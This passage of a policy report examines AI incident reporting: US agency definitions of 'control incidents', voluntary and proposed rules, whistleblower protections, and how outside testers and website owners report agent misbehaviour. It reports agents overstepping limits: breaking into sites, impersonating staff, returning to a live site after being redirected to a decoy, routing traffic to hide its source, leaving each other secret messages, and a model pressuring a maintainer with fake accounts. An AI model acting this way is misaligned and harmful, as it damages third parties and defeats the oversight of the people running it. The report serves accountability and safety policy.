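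The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises the policies, controls or security measures that its operator set to limit the task or keep humans in charge. It can happen during development, testing or use, with or without hacking, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies' examples include making payments, contacting outsiders and controlling physical machinery without authorisation. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

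This definition suits frontier developers much better than the ones in state law. It clearly covers the Hugging Face breach, and probably the visa applications and the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May. Like the definition that OpenAI proposed to California, it doesn't depend on a model's intent. People could still disagree about what counts as "significant". The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads, but the task force's broader process might still cover those.

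The agencies haven't described the definition consistently. In a press release four days later, NSA (2026) defined control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that read only the press release might think a secret message board on its own servers didn't count.

The first practice deals with technical controls, and several of its recommendations address things that went wrong in 2026. Developers should:

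- give agents only the access they need;
- use computing infrastructure once and then discard it where possible, so that agents can't leave each other messages;
- limit internet access to a list of approved sites and route it through a monitored gateway;
- state the limits of the task clearly in the agent's instructions;
- be able to stop agents quickly;
- assume that agents will often find and exploit any weakness.

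A list of approved sites would have blocked access to the State Department's website. The agencies also want developers to run drills, decide in advance how to score an incident's severity, and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems. Such a channel might have helped Hugging Face reach OpenAI sooner in July.

The later practices cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Hoefer highlights the calls to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyze the root cause and strengthen controls before testing resumes. A careful reconstruction before OpenAI restarted its cyber tests in July might have prevented the breach. The last three practices are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies offer channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to them.

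### What is binding

Before all of this, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, committing to what Fischer and Presta describe as four layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

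| Measure | What it asks of developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Safety teams, internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary commitments |
| Task force statement, 9 October | Immediate disclosure of incidents and repair of any harm | Officials call it an obligation but have named no statute or penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, 16 October | Ten steps, including notifying the government | Voluntary, though the agencies "strongly encourage" them |
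| State laws | Reports of critical safety incidents | Binding, with a very high threshold |

A company that missed the accord's deadline would break a promise to the president, which is embarrassing but not in itself illegal. Consumer law might make the promise partly enforceable. If a company told the public that an independent auditor was checking its controls when it hadn't hired one, the FTC could accuse it of deception.

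On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call set no deadlines.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could turn these requests into law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in how much the regulator could find out about an incident, and when.

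Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. An official looking into the visa applications would have no federal rule on test environments to judge Anthropic's conduct by.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Before approving it, officials could ask what had gone wrong in testing, which would be a real improvement. But they might never get to ask about a research model the company didn't plan to release, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

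The SAFE AI Act would help investigations most, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they might see an incident before anyone reports it. The bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability should encourage better precautions, but it would also give companies a financial reason not to report incidents the evaluators missed. The bill is only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

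### Speed and trust

Speed is the best argument for relying on voluntary reports in the meantime. Cyber incident reporting shows how long a mandatory rule can take. The US government long depended on companies to report cyberattacks voluntarily, but decided after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks that it wasn't learning enough. Congress passed a reporting law in 2022. It will give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed the statutory deadline for the detailed rule and then its September target. The rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). By contrast, NIST,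 NSA and CISA published their AI practices a week after Anthropic's disclosure and can revise them at any time.

A voluntary report can also be quicker to send. Anthropic didn't need its lawyers to establish that 20 unprocessed forms met a legal definition before it contacted the State Department.

The other argument is about trust, since engineers may be more open with an agency that wants to understand a failure than with one that might punish it. NIST is a good candidate because it writes standards and doesn't prosecute. In May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

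Companies have much more reason to worry about reporting to the task force. Its co-chair Andrew Ferguson also runs the FTC, which was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI when Anthropic came forward. On the day Anthropic briefed the task force, the task force's leaders publicly called the model's activity "unauthorized and fraudulent". They may have been right to be angry, but a public accusation of fraud could lead lawyers at other companies to advise against voluntary reporting.

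### When a developer has reason to stay silent

One reason for Anthropic to report was that the government, which was the affected party, already had the 20 forms and might have traced them. The company would then have had to explain both what its model did and why it hadn't reported it. But this risk isn't always enough to make a company report. OpenAI said nothing to the Australian government about the Medicare portal for a month.

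Reputation probably mattered too. Anthropic wants to be known for safety and says it is trying to publish reports on its models' behaviour more often than its usual schedule requires. Yet a developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will look more accident-prone than one that never searches. Anthropic was also about to go public. That makes hiding an incident riskier, because investors could sue if it came out later, but it also raises the financial cost of each disclosure.

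A company that reports first may also hope to influence the rules. Anthropic described the incidents as minor before anyone else had described them, and its disclosure led directly to the federal demand for reports. It is doubtful that this helped the company. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that, in a securities filing a few weeks later, Anthropic warned that its political engagement could leave it "disproportionately or selectively targeted" by government bodies, including through investigations, licensing restrictions and visa actions against its staff. A company with that fear might report early to avoid giving officials a grievance, or it might hold back because it thinks each report would give them a new one.

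These reasons, like the threat of a lawsuit, are weakest when an incident has no outside victim. If the model had opened the real visa form and closed it without submitting anything, the State Department would have had nothing to trace and no journalist would have had a story. Under the federal practices this would probably have been a near miss worth reporting, and Anthropic might well have reported it. A company under more commercial pressure, or on worse terms with the White House, could have fixed the practice page and kept testing without anyone outside the company knowing.

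## OpenAI's exit agreements: what makes employees speak or stay silent

When a developer finds a near miss on its own servers and doesn't disclose it, its employees may be the only people who could report it. A team at OpenAI saw the agents' message board in May 2026, and on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue in June. Any of them could in principle have contacted an authority. Two years earlier, a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements had shown how much an employee could lose by speaking.

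### The agreements and the open letter

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2024). Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often likely to be worth millions of dollars.

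OpenAI backed down within a week. It told former employees in a memo, reported by NBC Los Angeles, that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It released most former staff from the clause, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), but not those whose agreements also bound the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, but Gizmodo described leaked documents that suggested he had, because he and other executives had signed papers containing it.

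OpenAI may well never have taken anyone's equity, but the threat to do so could still keep people quiet. It applied to former employees, who would otherwise have been freer to speak because they no longer had a job to lose.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, Right to Warn. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did all withheld their names. They asked companies for four commitments:

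- to drop agreements that ban criticism about risks, and not to punish critics through their equity;
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

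The signatories accepted that staff should try an anonymous channel first once a good one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to keep the freedom to go public.

### Why a dangerous practice may not be reportable

Removing the exit terms did not solve another problem the letter raised, which is that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law. California's general law covers every employee in the state, but only if they report such a breach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), an expert report commissioned by Governor Newsom, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. That could be dangerous without being illegal, and an employee who reported it might have had no protection.

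The regulatory gap therefore affects employees as well as companies. If no statute requires a developer to report an escaped agent, the developer breaks no rule by staying silent, and an engineer who reports the escape reveals nothing unlawful. The engineer may also struggle to find an authority with the power to act.

British law is more generous in that it can protect workers who report a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. But a worker who goes outside the company is usually safest reporting to a body on an official list, about a matter the list assigns to that body. A worker worried about a foundation model still in testing may have no obvious body to report to.

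New duties on companies reduce the problem. Once a law requires developers to follow their safety policies, an employee who reports a breach of those policies is also reporting a breach of the law.

### What SB 53 added

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the California law now lets any employee report a developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or not complying with its published safety framework. The state's general whistleblower law protects such reports to any government or law enforcement agency, and to a manager or colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

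A smaller group, which the Act calls "covered employees", can also report dangers that don't involve a violation of the law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report the danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

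A covered employee at OpenAI who wanted to report the message board in May 2026 would probably not have had legal protection for reporting the board itself. A few notes between agents about a missing file would hardly have suggested a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. The board wasn't a critical safety incident either, so OpenAI had no duty to report it. The employee's best argument would have been that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. If OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its framework described, as the Attorney General alleges, any employee who noticed could have reported that with legal protection. An employee's protection therefore depends on how the company writes its framework, since vague promises are harder to break.

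A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. According to the statute as published by FindLaw, the company must give whoever made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses each quarter with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a higher standard. An employee who used the channel properly could therefore lack protection if the company identified them.

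The remedies are fairly strong. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can block a dismissal before trial, taking into account whether it would discourage other employees from speaking up. If the company loses, the judge can also make it pay the employee's legal fees. But the state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to report an incident.

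It is less clear what happens after a report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 therefore protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, without giving anyone a clear duty to act on them.

### Who is left out

Contractors are the largest group without protection under SB 53. Early drafts covered them, along with board members and all employees, but lawmakers narrowed the bill in its last weeks. The California State Assembly listed the removal of contractors among the amendments. Developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the Act leaves some of the people most likely to see an incident unprotected. Employees outside risk roles are protected when they report breaches of the law,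 but not other dangers. It is not yet clear which employees have risk roles, because "responsible for addressing risk" could mean a small safety team or anyone who works on information security.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* compares SB 53 unfavourably with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which cover contractors and any safety hazard. It also says that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs. This is overstated, because the statute protects a covered employee who warns of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, although the threshold is very high. New York's existing whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and protects reports of a significant danger to even one person.

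### The EU and the federal bill

The EU's whistleblower directive has protected reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the directive gives employees enforceable protection if EU law governs their contracts. It also covers contractors, former staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It requires reasonable grounds rather than proof, so an employee could be protected for reporting an incident with an unreleased model even if a court later decided that the AI Act did not apply.

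Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have made a broader promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information from their work about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to think it true. The promise applies even if no law has been broken. However, an engineer in San Francisco would probably find the promise hard to enforce in court, and most of the leading developers' staff work outside the EU.

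Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labor committee. PolicySoup's page tracking the bill still listed it in committee in July 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

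Grassley's bill would do much to solve the legal problem. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Employees could go to a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress, even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement. An employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double back pay.

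In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but would change several parts. The bill protects a warning about a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond". In the case of the message board, OpenAI could have pointed out that it rebuilt the software service in July, and a court would have had to decide whether that was enough. The bill also doesn't cover breaches of state AI laws, which are currently the main American laws on frontier models. It doesn't mention equity or visas either, although an employee who depends on a company for both has unusually strong reasons to stay silent.

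| | Who is protected | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | All employees | Breaches of the law, including SB 53 | In force |
| SB 53's extra protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former staff and contractors under EU law | Breaches of the AI Act | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
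| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law; substantial and specific dangers | Bill, in committee in July 2026 |

### Company policies and the dismissals of 2026

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. It replaced the three-page document with a 13-page one in January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, had assessed the old policy and discussed its findings with OpenAI. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier developer and finds that it fully or partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI now treats AI safety as a separate category of concern, promises to acknowledge reports within two business days, and checks for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing some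 cases.

AIWI still found important gaps. The policy doesn't explain how employees can appeal, how independent the investigators are from management, or whether the company's promises are legally binding. It also leaves out some of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates, though OpenAI may meet them in practice.

Other companies have published less. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said its unpublished policy covered only breaches of the law, which leaves the same gap as the statutes. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said theirs also covered safety concerns where no rule had been broken. OpenAI told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could still limit some public statements, but not reports to regulators. It now uses non-disparagement agreements only when the company is bound too. These are the companies'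 own answers, and outsiders can't easily check them against unpublished policies. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one unnamed company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

A published policy also can't show how a company treats critics. In February 2026, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Resigning draws attention to a concern, but former employees usually still have to keep technical details confidential.

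The dismissals at OpenAI are more troubling. In October, Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that three former workers believed the company had punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. Later that month, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent Altman a letter asking him to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

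Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If any of the three had made a report that California law protects, and could show that the report contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired that person anyway. Being outspoken at work does not always count as making a protected report. Even if OpenAI's reasons were good, other employees might conclude that raising safety concerns is risky, because they know no more about the evidence than the public does.

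No public record shows an employee reporting any of the 2026 incidents to an authority, but such reports are normally confidential, so some may have been made. California's Attorney General must start producing anonymised annual summaries of covered employees' reports in 2027.

### Protection, anonymity and payment

Legal protection mostly helps after an employer has retaliated. An employee may win a retaliation case and still spend years without work in a small industry. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably tell a manager before they tell a regulator, so this figure is only limited evidence against internal reporting. But the law can make internal reporting riskier. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main securities whistleblower law,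 protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Anonymity can prevent retaliation rather than compensate for it afterward. It works best when many people know about a problem. If only five engineers had seen the message board, their manager could probably have guessed which of them reported it. An employee who reports anonymously may also find it harder to prove retaliation later, because the company can say it never knew who made the report.

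The third incentive is money. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to a case worth more than $1 million. It has paid out more than $2 billion. Under a similar system for fraud against the US government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

Some evidence suggests that rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. British financial regulators reviewed the American reward schemes in 2014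 and found no empirical evidence that payments had increased the number or quality of reports.

A copy of the SEC's system would not suit frontier AI well at present. The reward is a share of the penalty, so an employee who reports a lawful danger would get nothing. Even for a clear breach of SB 53, 30% of the maximum penalty would be $300,000 per violation, much less than the equity that some employees stand to lose. Under the EU's AI Act, a fine of €600 million would pay at least €60 million at the SEC's rates, but the EU has no such scheme. Securities law may become more useful as developers sell shares to the public. An employee could then seek a reward for reporting that the company had misled investors about its incidents, but not for reporting a danger it had described honestly.

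Protection against loss may matter more than a reward to people who already want to warn the public. AIWI offers legal support and defence grants. A law could go further by requiring companies that retaliate to replace lost equity, as Gitau and colleagues propose. The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 does not address companies taking equity back, so an employee might have to persuade a court that this counts as retaliation.

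### Leaks, false reports and trust

Companies' main objection to broad protection is that employees could leak valuable secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a campaign group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that developers had raised this with lawmakers. Gandhi also worried that if too many people had protection, more would use it unfairly. A report about a model's ability to help make a weapon could also be dangerous if it reached someone who wanted to make one.

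These are good reasons to be careful about public disclosure, but much weaker reasons for putting restrictions on confidential reports to the Attorney General, who can receive a trade secret without publishing it. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The 2024 open letter made a similar concession. Excluding contractors does little to protect secrets, since they already have access to the information and may go to a journalist if they have no protected way to report to an official.

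False or trivial reports are a burden, especially for an agency with few AI specialists. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. But the agency could set those aside, and it pays only for information that leads to a successful case. The reasonable cause requirement also denies protection to employees who invent a danger, while still protecting those who are honestly and reasonably mistaken.

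The effect on trust is harder to judge. Engineers who fear that a colleague will report them may write less down, which would make incidents harder to investigate, and a large reward could tempt someone to let a problem grow before reporting it. The SEC tries to limit these risks by letting employees report internally first. If they then contact the SEC within 120 days, it treats their tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report. A trusted internal channel can also work faster than any regulator, and might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the message board before the July outage.

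## Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI: what customers and outside testers can report

The first person to see a model misbehave may be a customer, an outside tester or the owner of a website that an agent has tried to enter, rather than someone who works for the model's developer. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, was testing agents when they tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.

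According to Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's site for benchmark answers, but there were none there. They probed the site for weaknesses, attempted an attack and posed as named members of Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site on its own computers, but they recognized the copy and returned to the real site twice. They reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, which describes three events that month.

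By the time Trajectory set up the copy, it must have known that its agents were using the live site, though perhaps not everything they were doing there. The copy was a weak remedy because the agents could still reach the internet. Trajectory has also admitted a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. It is less clear how Epoch found out. Neely mentions a honeypot, a decoy that attracts intruders and records what they do, but doesn't say who set it up.

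### Why both organisations published

Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts on the same day in November. No law seems to have required either of them to, because nobody was hurt and SB 53's reporting duty falls on companies that train frontier models.

Neely thinks each organisation published because it was certain the other would. This is plausible, since Trajectory could hardly stay silent about an attack that Epoch was about to describe. Both also had reputations to protect. But these pressures depended on the victim understanding the attack and being willing to write about it. A hospital that found a few strange requests in its website's records might block them without reporting them.

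Epoch proposed three minimum standards for companies that test AI models:

- informed consent before a test;
- active monitoring during it;
- full reporting afterwards.

Consent would have let Epoch refuse, or set limits on what the agents could do. But a tester can't ask every website that an agent might visit, so the consent standard probably means blocking agents from all sites except those that have agreed. Monitoring has to continue when one manager is away. The reporting standard is the hardest to enforce, because a tester that ignores it breaks no law and its victim may never have noticed the attack.

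Neely compares the two reports to Lloyd's Register, which rated ships for insurers decades before governments regulated them. The insurers had more leverage than Epoch does, because they could charge the owner of an unsafe ship more or refuse to cover it. Two candid reports about a harmless incident are weak evidence that voluntary publication will work in general, as Neely partly concedes.

### Why other outsiders stay quiet

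An outsider often can't tell whether the model was at fault. Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real organisations, and it had built one scenario around a made-up company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the name its engineers chose happened to match a real web domain. The models had been wrongly connected to the internet, although Anthropic notes that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The name, the connection and the model's behaviour all contributed to the attacks, and a tester who saw only the result could easily have misjudged the cause.

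AISI needed months to separate such causes after its own incident in July. *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately tested the models with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI (2026) writes that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI first worked on the security of its tests, then published its analysis of the model's part in this on 23 October.

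Few customers have AISI's expertise, and developers' tools don't settle whether the model was at fault. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns customers that a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. An accountancy firm that sees only a strange result has even less evidence, and may reasonably assume that it wrote a bad instruction.

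Contracts can also discourage disclosure. Testers usually promise to keep a client's information confidential. Terms of use commonly ban attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a customer who explains how a fault arose may be admitting to a breach. The METR investigators' agreement with OpenAI, for example, let the company remove non-public information from their report. There is little public evidence on how often contracts stop someone from reporting an incident, partly because people silenced by a contract can't disclose that it stopped them.

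The evidence that organisations avoid publicity is also limited, though some of it is direct. After Anthropic's models misused several organisations' websites, some of those organisations asked Anthropic not to name them. A customer may fear that disclosing an incident will make its product look unsafe, and a tester may fear losing the developers who pay it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that companies stop sharing when they expect penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum is an industry body and was writing mainly about developers, but a small testing company is probably even less able to afford a lawsuit.

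The best-documented obstacle to reporting is that people don't know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found that many researchers who look for flaws didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. The Forum similarly says that some information never reaches the people who need it because nobody has the job of receiving it. EU law will eventually require deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider about certain risks, but most customers elsewhere have no equivalent duty.

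### What legal protection testers have

SB 53's extra whistleblower protection covers only some of a frontier developer's employees, so it doesn't help an engineer at Trajectory. General employment law might prevent Trajectory from firing an engineer who reported a crime, but it wouldn't prevent a developer from switching to another tester.

Outside testers may also face legal risk under hacking laws. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 was written without a specific defence for such research. Developers often promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules of their reporting schemes, but those rules can be narrow. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt-based attack and accepts only three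 of them in its main scheme, according to Longpre and colleagues.

Even a generous promise from a developer protects a tester only against that developer. If Epoch had sued Trajectory over the October attacks on Epoch's website, the model developer's permission would not have been a defence.

Child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess in many countries, whatever the reason, so a tester who finds that a model will generate it may commit an offence by saving the output or attaching it to a report. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined included guidance on this.

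### Tracing an agent to whoever ran it

A website owner who wants to complain about an agent has to find out who is responsible. The site's records usually show an internet address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers. The cloud company may know which customer used the address, but not which model the customer ran. If the model ran on its developer's servers, the developer may have a record of the requests, but it needs to know what to search for.

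Agents can also make their requests harder to trace by sending them through another service. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that did this through urlquery.net, a web security service. A website they reached this way would normally have seen the service's address instead of theirs. The researchers, several of them from the AI research group Transluce, found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents. They linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. They also found activity from 6 March, at least two months before the incidents at Hugging Face, RubyGems and the German wiki.

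A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described failed attacks in May and June on a US Department of Education website and on Library and Archives Canada. The researchers found no case in which the agents had obtained non-public information. By 1 October, Canada saw no sign of a breach and OpenAI was still reviewing the findings, according to *AI agents made failed hacking attempts on Canada’s national archive* (Constantin, 2026). A government can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and an unsuccessful attack is easy to overlook among the many that any public website receives.

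Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists both the model and who ran it as unknown in a case from 14 October about agents searching historical newspapers. In another case from the same day, it names models from several developers, including MiniMax and xAI, that tried to get around website restrictions while taking benchmarks.

A model's name is useful but doesn't identify the operator who set its task. In Trajectory's test, the developer was responsible for how the model had learned to behave, while Trajectory had told it never to give up and had left it connected to the internet. A victim needs to reach the operator to stop an attack, and the developer needs to hear about the attack to check whether other customers' agents are doing the same.

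One solution would be to attach a signed identifier to every request an agent sends, with the operator's contact details and a reference number the developer could look up. Agents that pose as staff might remove or fake the identifier, so the operator's network should add it at a point the agents can't control. Websites could then treat unidentified agents with more suspicion. This wouldn't stop an operator who wanted to stay hidden, and requiring identification from everyone would threaten the privacy of human visitors. But Trajectory had no plan to attack anyone, and Epoch could have used the identifier to find out whom to contact.

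Better attribution would also help regulators connect complaints about different products. Developers could more easily show when a complaint was about someone else's agent, and would find it harder to dismiss complaints by claiming this falsely.

### Where outsiders can send a report

The public AI Incident Database collects published reports about each incident and lists the developer, the deployer and those affected. Its *Incident 1633* covers AISI's tests and attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5. The summary repeatedly uses words such as "reportedly" because the editors rely on what others have published, often news articles.

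Because of this dependence, the database's report counts mostly reflect how much people wrote about each case, and are a poor guide to how dangerous it was. The database lists 12 reports about the breach of Hugging Face, six about the Australian Medicare portal, and only one about an OpenAI agent that reportedly broke into an internal chip-design server. A near miss that nobody has published won't appear at all.

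The OECD's monitor has a similar weakness and relies partly on automation. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) covers both the wiki takeover and the Hugging Face breach in one entry. It includes an AI-generated summary and a warning that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The AI Incident Database gives the Hugging Face breach a separate entry, so researchers counting incidents could get different totals for the same events depending on which database they use.

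In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information privately with each other about exploitable flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements, though it doesn't identify any. Members can share facts that no company would publish, but customers, testers and governments aren't included. The Forum is considering how to share information with governments and add other developers.

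Most existing channels for outside reports ask for different information. Longpre and colleagues found that one form had 53 fields and another seven. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Organisations that receive a report don't normally pass it on, so someone who finds a flaw that affects several developers' models has to tell each developer separately.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to fix this with a single form. It has six required questions and shows others only when they are relevant. The person reporting can download the finished report or send it to several developers, databases and security organisations at once. The form accepts hazards as well as incidents, so a customer doesn't have to prove that harm occurred. The main remaining problem is that recipients don't have to investigate. FLARE-AI also can't make a developer disclose how many other customers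 have reported the same flaw.

### Open models and agents that others run

Trajectory's agents used frontier models, whose developers are at least identifiable. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that laws such as New York's RAISE Act miss many other agents because coverage depends on the resources used to train a model. Matias and Zhang would instead consider how independently an agent acts, which tools it has and where people use it.

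Matias and Zhang's strongest example is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model doesn't see the requests or the answers, so requiring only developers to report won't reveal many incidents. They want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that deploy the model. They also think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest. A tester who depends on a developer for work has such a conflict.

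Recent evidence supports their concern. They note that University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. These were experiments, but Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a British government warning about real attacks by agents, which had taken some services offline. The warning attributes the low cost of such attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Even with a commercial model, a reseller also hides the real user from the developer.

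The objection to a broad reporting duty is that serious cases could get lost among minor ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future. If one in a million caused a reportable event each day, there would be about 2,000 reports a day. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions produce too many reports and vague ones produce inconsistent reports. It would leave near misses mainly to voluntary sharing. Its members have an interest in a narrow duty because they would have to comply with it, but the concern is fair.

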